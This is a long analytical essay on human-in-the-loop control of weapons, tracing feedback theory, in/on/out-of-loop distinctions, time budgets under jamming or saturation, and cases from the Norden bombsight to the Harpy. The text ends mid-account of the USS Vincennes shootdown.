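# Human-in-the-loop control of military robots when speed or a lost link leaves no time for human decisions

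## What it means to have a human in the loop

Under human-in-the-loop control, a machine carries out a task but must wait, at some point, for a person to agree. In military use the phrase nearly always concerns force. A drone, an armed ground vehicle or an air-defence battery may find, track and aim at a target, but a person decides whether it fires. Officials have long used the phrase to reassure people about armed robots. In 2019, there was public alarm over ATLAS, an American project to put AI targeting into combat vehicles. The US Department of Defense responded that humans would always make the final decision on whether armed robots can shoot, as Ryder (2019) recounts in *Killer robots already exist, and they've been here a very long time*.

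Two situations make it hard to keep a human in the loop. The first is an engagement that moves faster than a person can decide, as when fast missiles arrive in numbers or machines fight machines. The second is a lost link, which means that a remotely controlled machine no longer receives its operator's commands. This can happen when the machine is far from its operator and the radio connection fails, perhaps because the enemy is jamming it. How much a human can still control in either situation depends on how control works, and "loop" is an engineering term for this with a fairly exact meaning.

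### The feedback loop

A feedback loop has four steps: sense, compare, act, and sense again. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature the householder chose, turns the heating up or down, and reads the room again. The last step closes the loop. Without it, the heating would be set by a guess, which nothing would correct if somebody left a window open.

Engineers had such devices long before they had a general theory of them. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering cites the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines. The theory came out of work on gunnery. In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and went to work on anti-aircraft fire. In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), the historian Peter Galison explained to Sina Najafi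 that a shell needed up to 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane was going to be.

Wiener and his partner Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would learn one pilot's habits from the last few tens of seconds of radar track and forecast where he would go next. It failed as a weapon because its forecasts never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. The project's lasting idea was feedback as a general account of purposeful action, in which the difference between the intended and actual motion becomes the next input. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) applied this idea to ships' rudders, thermostats and a hand reaching for a pencil.

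People were inside the loop from the start. Most fire-control systems of the time included a human gun-pointer, and Wiener wanted the equations to include the gun-pointer's characteristics as well as the machinery's. A gunner takes a moment to issue a command after deciding on it, and the gun takes a moment to turn. Najafi and Galison explain that it made no difference to the mathematics which lag was human.

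Wiener's example of a person in a loop is a railway signalman, who pulls levers in a tower to move switches and signals down the line. A switch may freeze in place, or snow may bend a signal arm, so indicators in the tower show the actual position of each, and the signalman acts on what they show. Wiener calls him a "human link" in the chain of feedback. He is a useful standard for judging military claims that a human is in the loop, because he knows the actual state of the thing he controls, understands it, and has time to act on it.

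### What a delay does to the loop

Late reports can ruin a loop even when every report is accurate. Take an operator who steers a drone along a line, and suppose that at each step he corrects by the full amount of the error he last heard about:

new error = current error - error last reported

Suppose an operator is steering a drone that starts 10 metres to the right of its line. If the reports he gets are current, he corrects by 10 metres and the error is gone in one step. If every report arrives one step late, he has no report at first, so the error stays at 10. He then receives the report of the original 10 and corrects, which puts the drone on its line. But the next report describes the drone's position before that correction and still shows an error of 10, so he pushes the drone 10 metres to the left of the line. The errors run 10, 10, 0, -10, -10, 0, 10, and the cycle repeats forever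 because each correction is the one that was needed a step earlier.

Engineers call this hunting, and Wiener describes a ship's rudder that overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, until the steering gear breaks down. Gentler corrections prevent this. If the operator removes only half of the reported error each time, the sequence becomes 10, 10, 5, 0, -2.5, -2.5, -1.25, 0, and the swings die away. If he removes one and a half times the error, they grow. Wiener derives a similar limit for an apparatus that simply delays its input, where the feedback strength can be at most 1. An operator with a delayed picture can therefore still have a stable loop, but correcting the error takes longer, and he may not have enough time.

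Wiener also advised computer designers to keep people out of the middle of a long computation and involve them only at the very beginning and the very end, because the slowest step in a chain of operations limits the speed of the whole chain. The same reasoning applies to a chain of machines that has to hit a missile, and it is the engineering argument for moving the human out of the loop.

### In, on and out of the loop

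A human is in the loop when the weapon attacks a target only after a person approves that attack. A human is on the loop when the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when no person can approve or stop individual attacks after the weapon is activated. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, uses much the same three classes for autonomous systems in general. A 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA used only two classes, systems with a human in the loop and systems without one.

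Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon with a human on the loop counts as autonomous because it can select and engage targets on its own, even though a supervisor may intervene.

With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to agree, which is called management by consent. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, which is called management by exception. The two may produce the same shots while the operator is alert and the screen is clear, but they differ when he does nothing. A weapon that needs his consent then holds its fire, while one that is subject only to his veto shoots. He may do nothing because he agrees, but also because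 he is busy with another target, has not yet understood the display, or has lost the link. Jamming the link therefore stops a weapon that needs consent, but leaves a weapon that runs under a veto operating with no human able to stop it.

A veto also tends to come late. Scharre points out that the machine keeps operating while a supervisor notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, and gets a correction through.

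These labels are less precise than they seem. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using them. His first complaint, in *The End of the Loop*, is that the right label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is keeping a set distance from the car ahead. Similarly, when a human pilot in a nearby fighter "calls plays" for an uncrewed aircraft, one can describe the pilot as in the loop, on it or out of it.

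DiNapoli's second, more serious complaint is that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for what the human contributes. An operator who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on is in the loop, and so is one who approves whatever the computer suggests out of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. His military example is C-RAM, a gun system that detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. A human certifies the target, but a former operator says that the human "just presses the button" and that the task approaches the limit of what people can react to in so short a time. DiNapoli would replace "human in the loop" with meaningful human control, a proposed standard under which people must understand, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force, though people disagree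 about exactly what it requires.

The label "human in the loop" seems to guarantee very little by itself. It does indicate what the weapon does when the person gives no input, which matters a great deal under jamming or time pressure.

### A shot cannot be taken back

The calculation for the drifting drone assumes that the next correction can undo the last one, which is true of steering but not of firing. The loop continues in a sense after a shell lands, because the gunner sees where it fell and adjusts. But the adjustment improves only the next shot and does nothing for a person the first shell hit by mistake. Control over any single shot therefore has to be exercised before it is fired.

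A person can sometimes still stop an attack after firing the weapon. CNAS (2021), from the same think tank, describes an engagement as a "detect-to-engage" sequence that runs from finding a target to attacking it. Some munitions complete the rest of this sequence alone once a person has fired them. With others, an operator can steer the munition until seconds before impact, and so can still abort the attack. Designers choose how late a person can intervene, but a lost link can end that ability sooner.

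According to Scharre, effective control over an autonomous system requires an operator who can predict how it will behave in a given environment, including where it will fail, and can correct it when it misbehaves. When a shot cannot be recalled, the operator cannot correct it, so control depends on prediction and on the limits people set in advance on where the weapon may attack, for how long, what kinds of object it may attack, and how many rounds it may fire.

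Such limits can reduce harm even when nobody is watching. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do between starting to fail and being corrected by a human. That depends on how dangerous the task and surroundings are and how long the correction takes. A commander who cannot shorten that time can still reduce the damage by loading fewer rounds, for instance, since in the worst case an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. He can also use the weapon only where there is little to hit by mistake. Scharre names undersea warfare as a setting without civilians where autonomous weapons could probably be lawful already, provided that people restrict them enough in time and space. Wiener's signalman also worked under such limits, because interlocks between his levers made some of the more disastrous combinations impossible, however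 tired he was.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, reached a similar view from recent battlefield experience. Many delegates to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons saw human control over the final trigger pull as the solution to the risks. CNA warned them that this approach was too narrow to protect civilians adequately. The drawback of limits is that people write them for the situations they expect, while a person who looks at the target at the last moment may see something that nobody expected.

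### The time budget

Whether a person can look at all is partly a matter of arithmetic. The time budget is the time between identifying a target and the last moment at which a shot can still succeed. For a human to approve each shot, everything that has to happen must fit inside it:

(distance at identification - last useful distance) / closing speed ≥ data time + link delay + decision time + firing time

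The last useful distance is the closest a target can get before shooting at it becomes pointless. Data time is how long the sensors and computers take to produce something an operator can read. Link delay is the time it takes to send the picture to the operator and the order back. Firing time is the time between the order and the shot.

Suppose a defending battery identifies a missile at 25 kilometres and must engage it by the time it is 2 kilometres away. The missile covers those 23 kilometres in about 77 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 26 seconds at 900 metres per second. If 20 missiles arrive together, a single operator has an average of 3.8 seconds for each at the lower speed and 1.3 seconds at the higher.

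Even these figures overstate the time the operator has to decide, because the equipment uses some of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the battery needs 8 seconds to process the data, 1 second for the link and 7 seconds to fire. Subtracting those 16 seconds leaves the operator about 61 seconds to decide on the slow missile and fewer than 10 on the fast one. The fast missile is three times as fast, but he has less than a sixth of the time to decide, because the equipment needs 16 seconds in both cases. With 20 fast missiles, and equipment that can handle all of them at once, he has about half a second for each.

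Identifying the fast missile at 50 kilometres would increase the time available from 26 seconds to 53. Quicker computers and launchers help a little, and more operators help if they can divide the targets among themselves without confusion. But an attacker can cancel these gains by sending more or faster missiles, and sending 20 more may well be easier than identifying them from twice as far away.

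The same condition covers the lost link. When the enemy cuts the connection, the link delay has no upper limit, so the sum on the right exceeds the time available, even if that is several hours. Speed and jamming both prevent the human decision from arriving before the robot must fire.

A human on the loop, who can veto an attack but does not have to approve it, also needs time to see the target, judge it and get the order through before the weapon fires. If time runs out, a weapon that needs consent holds fire and lets the missile through, while a weapon under a veto fires at something that no person has checked. Firing is plainly better for a warship with missiles inbound over open sea, but it might not be near an airport.

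### How exceptions wear the promise down

Peter W. Singer, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, begins *In the Loop?* (2009) by showing how absolutely people in the field spoke. "People will always want humans in the loop," the military scholar Eliot Cohen told him. Singer replies that people began to leave the loop long before robots arrived, at least since the Second World War, when the Norden bombsight calculated the moment for American bomber crews to release their bombs. He argues that a series of reasonable exceptions will make the promise to keep humans in the loop meaningless, without anyone having to repeal it.

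Keeping a human in the loop may not be possible when there are many robots. Uncrewed machines save personnel only if one person can run several of them. Under the US Army's plan at the time, two soldiers would supervise ten ground robots, which would still need permission to fire. But researchers had found that operators performed 50% worse on average when they controlled two drones instead of one, and a NATO study called having one operator control several vehicles very ambitious at best. If people cannot control that many machines, the machines have to do more on their own.

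If a robot fires only when a remote operator authorises it, an enemy can stop it from firing by breaking the connection. Officers told Singer that they disliked taking humans out of the loop but that there had to be a backup plan for a robot "fighting blind".

Lack of time can also limit the human's role. Singer lists C-RAM among the weapons that already fired without human command, whereas DiNapoli describes an operator who certifies the target. That the same system can be described both ways suggests that the operator does little. Robot makers had also built machines that automatically find a sniper and put a laser spot on him. An officer pointed out to Singer that a machine that can hit a man with a laser range finder can hit him with a bullet. People seem to object less to a machine that automatically responds to an attack than to one that automatically starts one.

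Letting a robot shoot down a mortar round does not logically commit a military to letting it shoot at people, though Singer calls this a slippery slope. He reports that a 2006 study from the Office of the Secretary of Defense suggested allowing armed autonomous systems to destroy hostile weapons but not to target suspected combatants. A military could also require a robot to hold its fire when it loses its link, and accept the resulting losses.

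The argument is better as an account of the pressure to relax human control. The enemy controls two of the three triggers, since he decides whether to jam the link and how many missiles to send and how fast. If the rule requiring human decisions lapses whenever the link fails or time runs short, he can make it lapse, and he will do so whenever the robots are less dangerous without their operators. An exception meant for emergencies may then cover most of a war. Singer adds that people come to trust machines with a record of finding the right targets, so each further permission seems like a smaller step.

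Singer also cites a 2005 report by the US Joint Forces Command, *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, which suggested that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. In 2016 Scharre could still write that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". What officials said did change, as DiNapoli's collection of their statements shows. In 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told the Senate that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could keep up. In 2021 a colonel responsible for defence against small drones said that his side had no authority to take the human out of the loop. By 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, asking himself whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore." The claim that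 a human would always be in the loop had been dropped within 15 years of Singer's essay, though such statements are poor evidence of what armies actually field.

### What the human is there to do

Scharre distinguishes three roles that people play today when semi-autonomous weapons select and attack targets. As essential operator, the person performs a step that the weapon needs to complete the attack. As moral agent, the person judges whether force is appropriate, for example whether destroying this target is worth the likely harm to bystanders. As fail-safe, the person can stop the weapon if it malfunctions or circumstances change.

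His example comes from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999 two American F-15E jets went to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia with an AGM-130, a weapon that a crew member steers from the aircraft using a camera in the weapon's nose. The crew launched it at coordinates from headquarters. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact the weapons officer said, "I'm ditching in this field", and steered the weapon into empty ground several hundred metres away. The tape later showed an unmistakable Serbian Orthodox church and no recognisable radar.

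One man filled all three roles within those seconds. He steered the weapon, judged that a church should not be hit, and stopped an attack that had gone wrong when someone supplied the coordinates. He could do this because the weapon was still steerable after launch, the link worked, and he had about nine seconds between the clearer picture and the decision. The operator facing 20 fast missiles has 1.3 seconds for each, by a generous estimate.

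Better sensors and software can take over the essential operator's work, and designers have good reason to let them. The moral agent's work is harder to hand over. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity as militaries expand* reports that Scharre, as a soldier, did not fire at a little girl, and that he believes a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have fired. He asked how anyone would write down in advance the difference between what is legal and what is right. A commander can make part of that judgement earlier, by deciding that a certain stretch of sea holds only warships, but not the part that depends on what can be seen at the time of the attack.

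Scharre prefers to combine machines, for speed and precision, with a human, for judgement. He calls this centaur warfighting, after the mixed teams of people and computers that play chess. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) note in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, a reply to him, that he expects humans to move from in the loop to on the loop more often as autonomous systems raise the tempo of operations. He also accepts that the approach has a limit, since in chess with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. Scharre likens this to automated defences against a mass of missiles or rockets, and he expects the time span in which people add nothing to lengthen as computers improve.

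A human can sometimes still act as a fail-safe when the other two roles are no longer possible. An operator who is too slow to judge each shot may still notice after the third that the battery is firing at the wrong things, and switch it off before it fires a fourth. But if a drone loses its link, the operator can't switch it off, and the only control left is whatever its designers and commander built into the mission before takeoff.

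## From the Norden bombsight to computer bomb release

The Norden bombsight, Singer's earliest example of people leaving the loop, was a mechanical computer. Carl Norden built it for the US Navy, and the Army Air Forces then planned their bombing of Germany around it. The sight calculated when to release the bombs and then released them automatically. Whether this took a decision away from anyone depends on what the bombardier, who aimed the bombs, had been deciding before.

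### When to let a bomb go

A bomb keeps the aircraft's forward speed as it falls, so it has to leave well before the aircraft is over the target. If we ignore air resistance, the time it takes to fall depends only on height:

time of fall = √(2 × height / g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. From 6,000 metres a bomb falls for about 35 seconds. If the aircraft is moving over the ground at 100 metres per second, the bomb travels about 3.5 kilometres forward in that time, so the bombardier has to release it when the target is still 3.5 kilometres ahead. The dropping angle is the angle between straight down and the line to the target at that moment:

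tan(dropping angle) = ground speed × time of fall / height = 100 × 35 / 6,000 ≈ 0.58

That makes the angle about 30 degrees. Each second of error in release timing moves the impact by 100 metres. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Daylight Precision Bombing* (2008) gives the lethal radius of a 500-pound bomb as 60 to 90 feet (18 to 27 metres). A man who pressed a button a quarter of a second late could miss for that reason alone.

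An error of 1 metre per second in the ground speed moves the impact by 35 metres, while an error of 10 metres in the height moves it by only about 3. The magazine takes an example from the historian Stephen McFarland, in which a B-17 bomber flies at 160 miles per hour and 23,000 feet. If the crew has the speed wrong by 2 miles per hour and the height by 25 feet, the bomb misses by 115 feet. By the formulas above, the speed error accounts for about 110 of those feet.

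The crew could not read ground speed off an instrument. An airspeed indicator shows speed through the air, but ground speed also depends on the wind. With older sights, the bombardier had to measure the wind, set it on a kind of slide rule and adjust his sights in the short time before the aircraft reached the target, and he often made mistakes. He also had to tell the pilot where to steer, which on some Army aircraft he did with hand signals or by pulling strings attached to the pilot's jacket.

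### How the Norden sight worked

The Norden sight measured the ground speed during the bomb run, from the apparent motion of the target.

The bombardier began by levelling a gyroscope that kept the sight steady when the aircraft rocked. This could take more than eight minutes, and strong turbulence could topple the gyroscope and force him to start again. He entered the aircraft's height, speed and heading, an estimate of the wind, and the "trail", a correction for how far air resistance makes a given type of bomb lag behind the aircraft.

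He then looked for the target through a small telescope. Once he had it on the crosshair, he engaged a mechanism that turned a prism in the telescope and tilted the line of sight steadily backwards as the aircraft approached. If every setting was right, the target stayed still on the crosshair. Usually the wind estimate was a little wrong and the target crept away, so he turned one control to cancel the forward or backward drift and another to cancel the sideways drift, then checked and corrected again. He was part of a feedback loop much like Wiener's, with his eye as the sensor and the crosshair as the reference.

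When the drift stopped, he had also measured his ground speed. Suppose the target is 12 kilometres ahead of the aircraft in the example. The tangent of the sighting angle, which is the distance divided by the height, is then 2. The aircraft covers 100 metres each second, so the tangent falls by 100/6,000, or 1/60, each second. The bombardier finds this rate, which is the ground speed divided by the height, when he steadies the crosshair. Multiplying it by the 35 seconds of fall gives 0.58, the tangent of the dropping angle.

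The calculator did this with a wheel pressed against a spinning disc. The wheel turns faster the further it sits from the disc's centre, so its position sets a rate. According to Glenn's Museum, which displays a disassembled one, the calculator continuously recalculated the release as the sighting angle changed.

The sight also steered the aircraft. Pilots had found it hard to hold a course as exactly as the sight required, so Norden, and later Honeywell, connected it to an autopilot. When the bombardier turned the sight to keep the target centred, the autopilot turned the aircraft to match. During the bomb run, the bombardier was effectively flying the aircraft, without the delay of signalling to a pilot.

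Two markers on a scale controlled the release. One marked the dropping angle, and the other moved towards it as the current angle to the target changed. In the example they meet after 85 seconds, when the tangent of the current angle has dropped from 2 to 0.58. The sight then released the bombs, but only if the bombardier had set a trigger, according to *The Norden Bombsight*, an illustrated guide to its controls. The bombardier therefore gave consent in advance, and the sight timed the release.

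All this saved time. The 1931 production model could find a solution in as little as 6 seconds, while Norden's previous design needed 50 seconds to measure the ground speed. A bomb run could be as short as 30 seconds.

### Accuracy in tests and in combat

In early tests in 1931, half of the bombs aimed with the prototype fell within 35 feet (11 metres) of the target from 4,000 feet. By 1940 the president of Norden's company, Theodore Barth, was claiming that a 15-foot square was not a very difficult target from 30,000 feet. In ordinary practice that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the average Air Corps bombardier missed by 400 feet (120 metres) from 15,000 feet.

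The officers who drew up the 1941 air war plan didn't believe the bombsight's advertising. They gave a bomber at 20,000 feet a 1.2% chance of hitting a target 100 feet square, and estimated that destroying one would take about 220 bombers. The chance that all 220 would miss is 0.988^220, or about 7%.

Bombing was less accurate in combat than in practice. The American air planners' *AWPD 42 Tab C* lists average errors over occupied Europe from 390 to 2,890 feet, for crews who had had little chance to train. In 1943 the average was 1,200 feet (370 metres). Bombers flew higher in combat, but height explains only a small part of the increase, since a 400-foot error from 15,000 feet corresponds to about 560 feet from 21,000, the Eighth Air Force's average height over the war. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* adds that only 16% of the bombs in 1943 fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. With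 ordinary scatter, an average error of 1,200 feet would put around 40% inside that circle, so perhaps the average leaves out the wildest misses.

In the October 1943 raid on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, one bomb in ten landed within 500 feet of the target, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*. The Americans lost 60 of the more than 250 bombers they sent.

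The official survey of 1945, which Air University Press reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), found that only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of them over the whole war. The best month was February 1945, at 70%. A postwar analysis that the magazine cites gives a higher figure for the Eighth Air Force, nearly 32%, but that still means about two-thirds of the bombs fell more than 1,000 feet away.

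The survey attributes the poor accuracy to cloud, smoke screens, hurried training, and German defences that left crews little time over the target and forced them to fly in formation. Cloud and smoke could keep bombardiers from seeing the target, which they had to do to hold the crosshair on it. Over Japan, the jet stream also carried bombers over the target too fast for the sight to compensate.

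Commanders responded partly by changing what they bombed. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the B-29 bombers in the Mariana Islands, concluded that high-altitude precision bombing would not defeat Japan in time. On 9 March 1945, he sent the bombers low over Tokyo at night with incendiaries, killing some 84,000 people. He made that decision on his own initiative, partly because of the bombsight's limits.

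### Bombing on the leader's signal

Two years earlier, as a colonel in England, LeMay had put his group's best bombardiers in the lead aircraft and ordered every other crew to drop its bombs when the leader did. The other bombardiers watched for bombs to fall from the aircraft in front instead of finding the target and steadying a crosshair on it themselves.

If 18 bombers fly in such a formation with 10 bombs each, one man aims 180 bombs. If the other crews take half a second to react, their bombs travel an extra 50 metres, and the width of the formation spreads them further. Accuracy still improved, because a good bombardier's aim, even with that spread, was better than the aim of 18 men of varying skill. Aircraft had also tended to drift into one another when each steered by its own sight towards the same point. By 1945 the Eighth Air Force was putting up to 60% of its bombs within 1,000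 feet of the target, partly because it was also flying much lower and facing fewer German fighters.

If 18 bombardiers aim separately, one who mistakes a housing estate for the factory drops only his own 10 bombs in the wrong place, but if they all follow a leader, the leader's mistake puts all 180 there. A following crew could in principle have held its bombs back, but its bombardier had not aimed for himself, so he had nothing to check the leader's aim against.

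Every bomber in the formation still had a human in the loop, but only one person was judging where the bombs would land. Their commander, not a computer, had removed the other 17 from the decision, for good reasons. The phrase "shared control and cognition by humans, machines, and doctrine", from the subtitle of O'Mara's *The socio-technical construction of precision bombing* (2011), fits this arrangement well.

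### The Bat

Nobody could change the path of a Norden-aimed bomb once it had left the aircraft. The US Navy's Bat, ready for combat in January 1945, could steer itself after release. It was a glider carrying a 1,000-pound bomb, with a radar in its nose, and it flew towards whatever reflected the radar's signal. Parsch (2003), in *Bureau of Standards SWOD MK 9/ASM-N-2 Bat*, calls it the first operational guided missile that needed no operator input after launch. Released at its maximum range of 32 kilometres, it would glide for about four minutes at 480 kilometres per hour.

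The crew still chose what to attack. Alpers describes a patrol from Okinawa on 27 May 1945 in which Lieutenant Leo Kennedy, under orders to destroy any enemy shipping he could find, saw a group of ships through a gap in the clouds. He had more say over his target than a bombardier over Germany, whose orders specified the target.

But the Bat could undo the choice of target. Near land, its seeker tended to home on docks and even mountains, because they reflected radar too. The weapon's first known use, which Air & Space Forces Magazine dates to 23 April 1945, was against ships in Balikpapan Harbor on Borneo, the kind of place where the seeker performed worst. A bomb aimed with a Norden sight that missed its factory fell at random nearby, whereas a Bat that lost its ship could fly accurately into something else. When a weapon controls its final path, it can also end up controlling which target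 it hits, even if nobody intended that.

The Bat counts as a semi-autonomous weapon by intent, because its crew selected a ship and the seeker was only supposed to guide the weapon to it. It had no control link for an enemy to jam, but its radar could be confused. A live test against an old battleship in 1948 went badly, partly because of interference from other radars. Parsch reports that the Navy withdrew the weapon in the early 1950s. Designers of terminal guidance for today's drones face the same problem of keeping the seeker on the selected target.

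### A B-52 over Iraq

Singer's next example comes from the 1991 Gulf War. He quotes Captain Doug Fries, a B-52 radar navigator, describing how a computer opened the bomb bay doors and dropped the weapons into the dark. Read alone, the quote suggests that the crew played no active part.

The scene comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The BUFF at War* (1992), which includes much more of Fries's account. Singer sets it in Fries's own B-52, but the article describes "one plane" in the third person. Three B-52s flew a few hundred feet above the desert on the first night of the war to attack an Iraqi air base. Shortly before the release, the navigator told the pilot to climb. The pilot reported that he had the target in sight, and he made a last steering correction. The computer opened the doors and released three dozen 1,000-pound bombs over the taxiways only after that.

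The computer controlled the instant of release, but people had fixed nearly everything else in advance. The crews received their first-night targets in mid-December and spent a month memorising them, along with the routes and timing. Planners had scheduled the mission almost to the second, and crews had to keep to that schedule exactly because arriving a few seconds early or late could mean a collision with another B-52.

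In one respect, the B-52 crew had more to do on this run than a B-17 crew with a Norden sight. The B-52's pilot made the final correction himself, whereas the Norden's autopilot steered for the bombardier. Both aircraft released their bombs automatically. After half a century of better computers, the bomb bay doors were automatic too.

Later missions left crews less time. Against Iraqi troops in the field, reconnaissance would find a target when the bombers were about an hour away and send its coordinates through a radar aircraft. The crew entered them into the navigation computer and refined the aim by radar or infrared camera in the last few minutes. Satellite navigation had made the computer so accurate that, on bomb runs deep in Iraq, the bombardier had to make little or no adjustment to the final radar aim. He needed less skill to aim at the right point, but looking at the target could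 still have helped if someone had sent the wrong coordinates.

### The Harpy

The Harpy, an Israeli drone with a warhead, goes further than any of these. Its operators launch it from the ground towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. The drone circles there, and when it detects a radar signal that matches a type in its memory, it dives at the source and explodes.

The people who launch a Harpy need not know where any particular radar is, or whether there is one. They choose a type of object and an area to search, whereas the Bat's crew had a ship in view and the B-52's crew had an air base on their charts. The drone then picks the individual target, which makes it an autonomous weapon system with the human out of the loop. The Harpy was already in service when Scharre wrote that such weapons "generally do not exist".

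Military radars suit this treatment better than most targets because few civilian objects emit similar signals, so the drone doesn't have to recognise a shape in a cluttered picture. But a seeker that follows radar signals cannot detect what surrounds the antenna, and the enemy may have parked the radar beside a hospital since the operators drew the search area. The operators have to deal with that risk before launch, through their choice of area, radar types and flight time.

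Cutting a control link would not protect the radar either, because the Harpy can attack without one. The defender can switch the radar off so that the seeker has no signal to follow, but the defender then loses the use of the radar, which may be all the attacker wanted to achieve.

### What the Norden took over

The table shows who or what controls each part of the attack. For the Harpy, the moment of release has two parts, because people choose when to launch the drone and the drone starts its own dive.

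| Weapon | Choice of target | Moment of release | Final path |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 with its own Norden sight | Commanders; the bombardier finds it | The sight, once the bombardier sets the trigger | Unguided fall |
| B-17 following a lead aircraft | Commanders; the lead bombardier finds it | The lead aircraft's sight; other crews copy it | Unguided fall |
| Bat | The launching crew | The launching crew | The Bat's radar seeker, sometimes to the wrong object |
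| B-52, first night of the 1991 war | Planners, weeks ahead | The navigation computer, on the planners' schedule | Unguided fall |
| Harpy | The drone, within an area and radar types that people set | People launch it; the drone starts its dive | The drone's radar seeker |

Singer is right that the Norden sight took over the timing of the release, though not the choice of target. Before the Norden, a bombardier released his bombs when the target crossed a wire in his sight, which he had set using his own calculation. He did not judge again at that moment whether the target was a proper one to bomb. The Norden did the same calculation faster and acted on it without the delay of human reaction. In Scharre's terms, it took over part of the essential operator's work and left the bombardier as moral agent and fail-safe, at least until the markers met and the sight released the bombs.

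Timing the release by hand would not have spared houses near the factory. Bombs would have hit them too, but less predictably. So although a one-second difference in release moves the impact by 100 metres, and there may be houses 100 metres from the factory, that is not a good reason to treat timing as a choice of target.

The atomic bombings show the division between aiming a bomb and deciding to use it. The crews used Norden sights over both Hiroshima and Nagasaki. At Hiroshima the bombardier, Major Thomas Ferebee, sighted his aiming point, a bridge, from 12 miles away, and the bomb exploded about 240 metres from it. At Nagasaki the miss was about 460 metres. The bombs were so powerful that these errors hardly mattered to the people below. Their fate depended on President Truman and his commanders, who decided to use the weapon and chose the cities.

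The table shows militaries handing over different parts of the attack to machines at different times, depending on the weapon and the target, rather than steadily taking people out of the loop. The Bat of 1945 steered itself to impact, while the B-52 of 1991 still dropped unguided bombs at a place its crew had studied for a month. Of these five cases, only the Harpy was designed to pick its own individual target. LeMay's formations would have given Singer better evidence that people were losing their say as early as the Second World War, because most of the bombardiers in them stopped aiming even though their equipment had not changed.

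## Two air-defence shootdowns: USS Vincennes and Patriot

Navies and armies have let machines fire at incoming missiles for decades because there is so little time to respond. Singer's two examples of people deferring to a computer with fatal results both come from this kind of defence. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The official inquiries support his view of the Patriot case much better than his view of the Vincennes, where the computer had the right data and the crew misread it.

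### Aegis, Phalanx and C-RAM

Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes, links a radar that can follow many aircraft at once to computers, displays and weapons. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, it compresses the sequence from detection to engagement into seconds. Singer lists four modes:

| Mode | What Aegis does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
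| Semi-Automatic | Helps the crew judge targets | Decide, with the system, when to shoot and at what |
| Automatic Special | Decides how to carry out the crew's priorities | Set the priorities, such as bombers before fighters |
| Automatic | Sends data to the operators but works without them | Watch, and override if necessary |
| Casualty | Does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit | Override, if there is time |

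People can override Aegis in any mode, so a human is in the loop in Semi-Automatic and on the loop in the other three. The crew can therefore choose whether the weapon needs a person's consent to fire or fires unless a person vetoes it. The Ship Self-Defense System, which coordinates a ship's sensors and close-range weapons, offers a similar choice. It can recommend an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons itself, according to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text.

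The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. Its land version is C-RAM, the gun whose operator "just presses the button". Crews can also keep the gun from firing. On the day the Vincennes shot down the airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on.

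### Iran Air Flight 655, minute by minute

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the shootdown from the USS Vincennes's data tapes and witness accounts. Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking ships in the Persian Gulf, where American warships were escorting tankers. An attack had damaged an American warship, the USS Stark, the year before, and commanders had since told captains that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. Intelligence also warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend.

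On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. At 10:13 Iranian time, the cruiser and the frigate Montgomery opened fire on the boats. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes was still fighting them when Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai.

The airliner, an Airbus A300, took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17, from an airport that also served the Iranian air force. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The Vincennes's radar picked up the Airbus 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, heading for the ship. An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable when the track first appeared but did not identify the track as the late Dubai flight.

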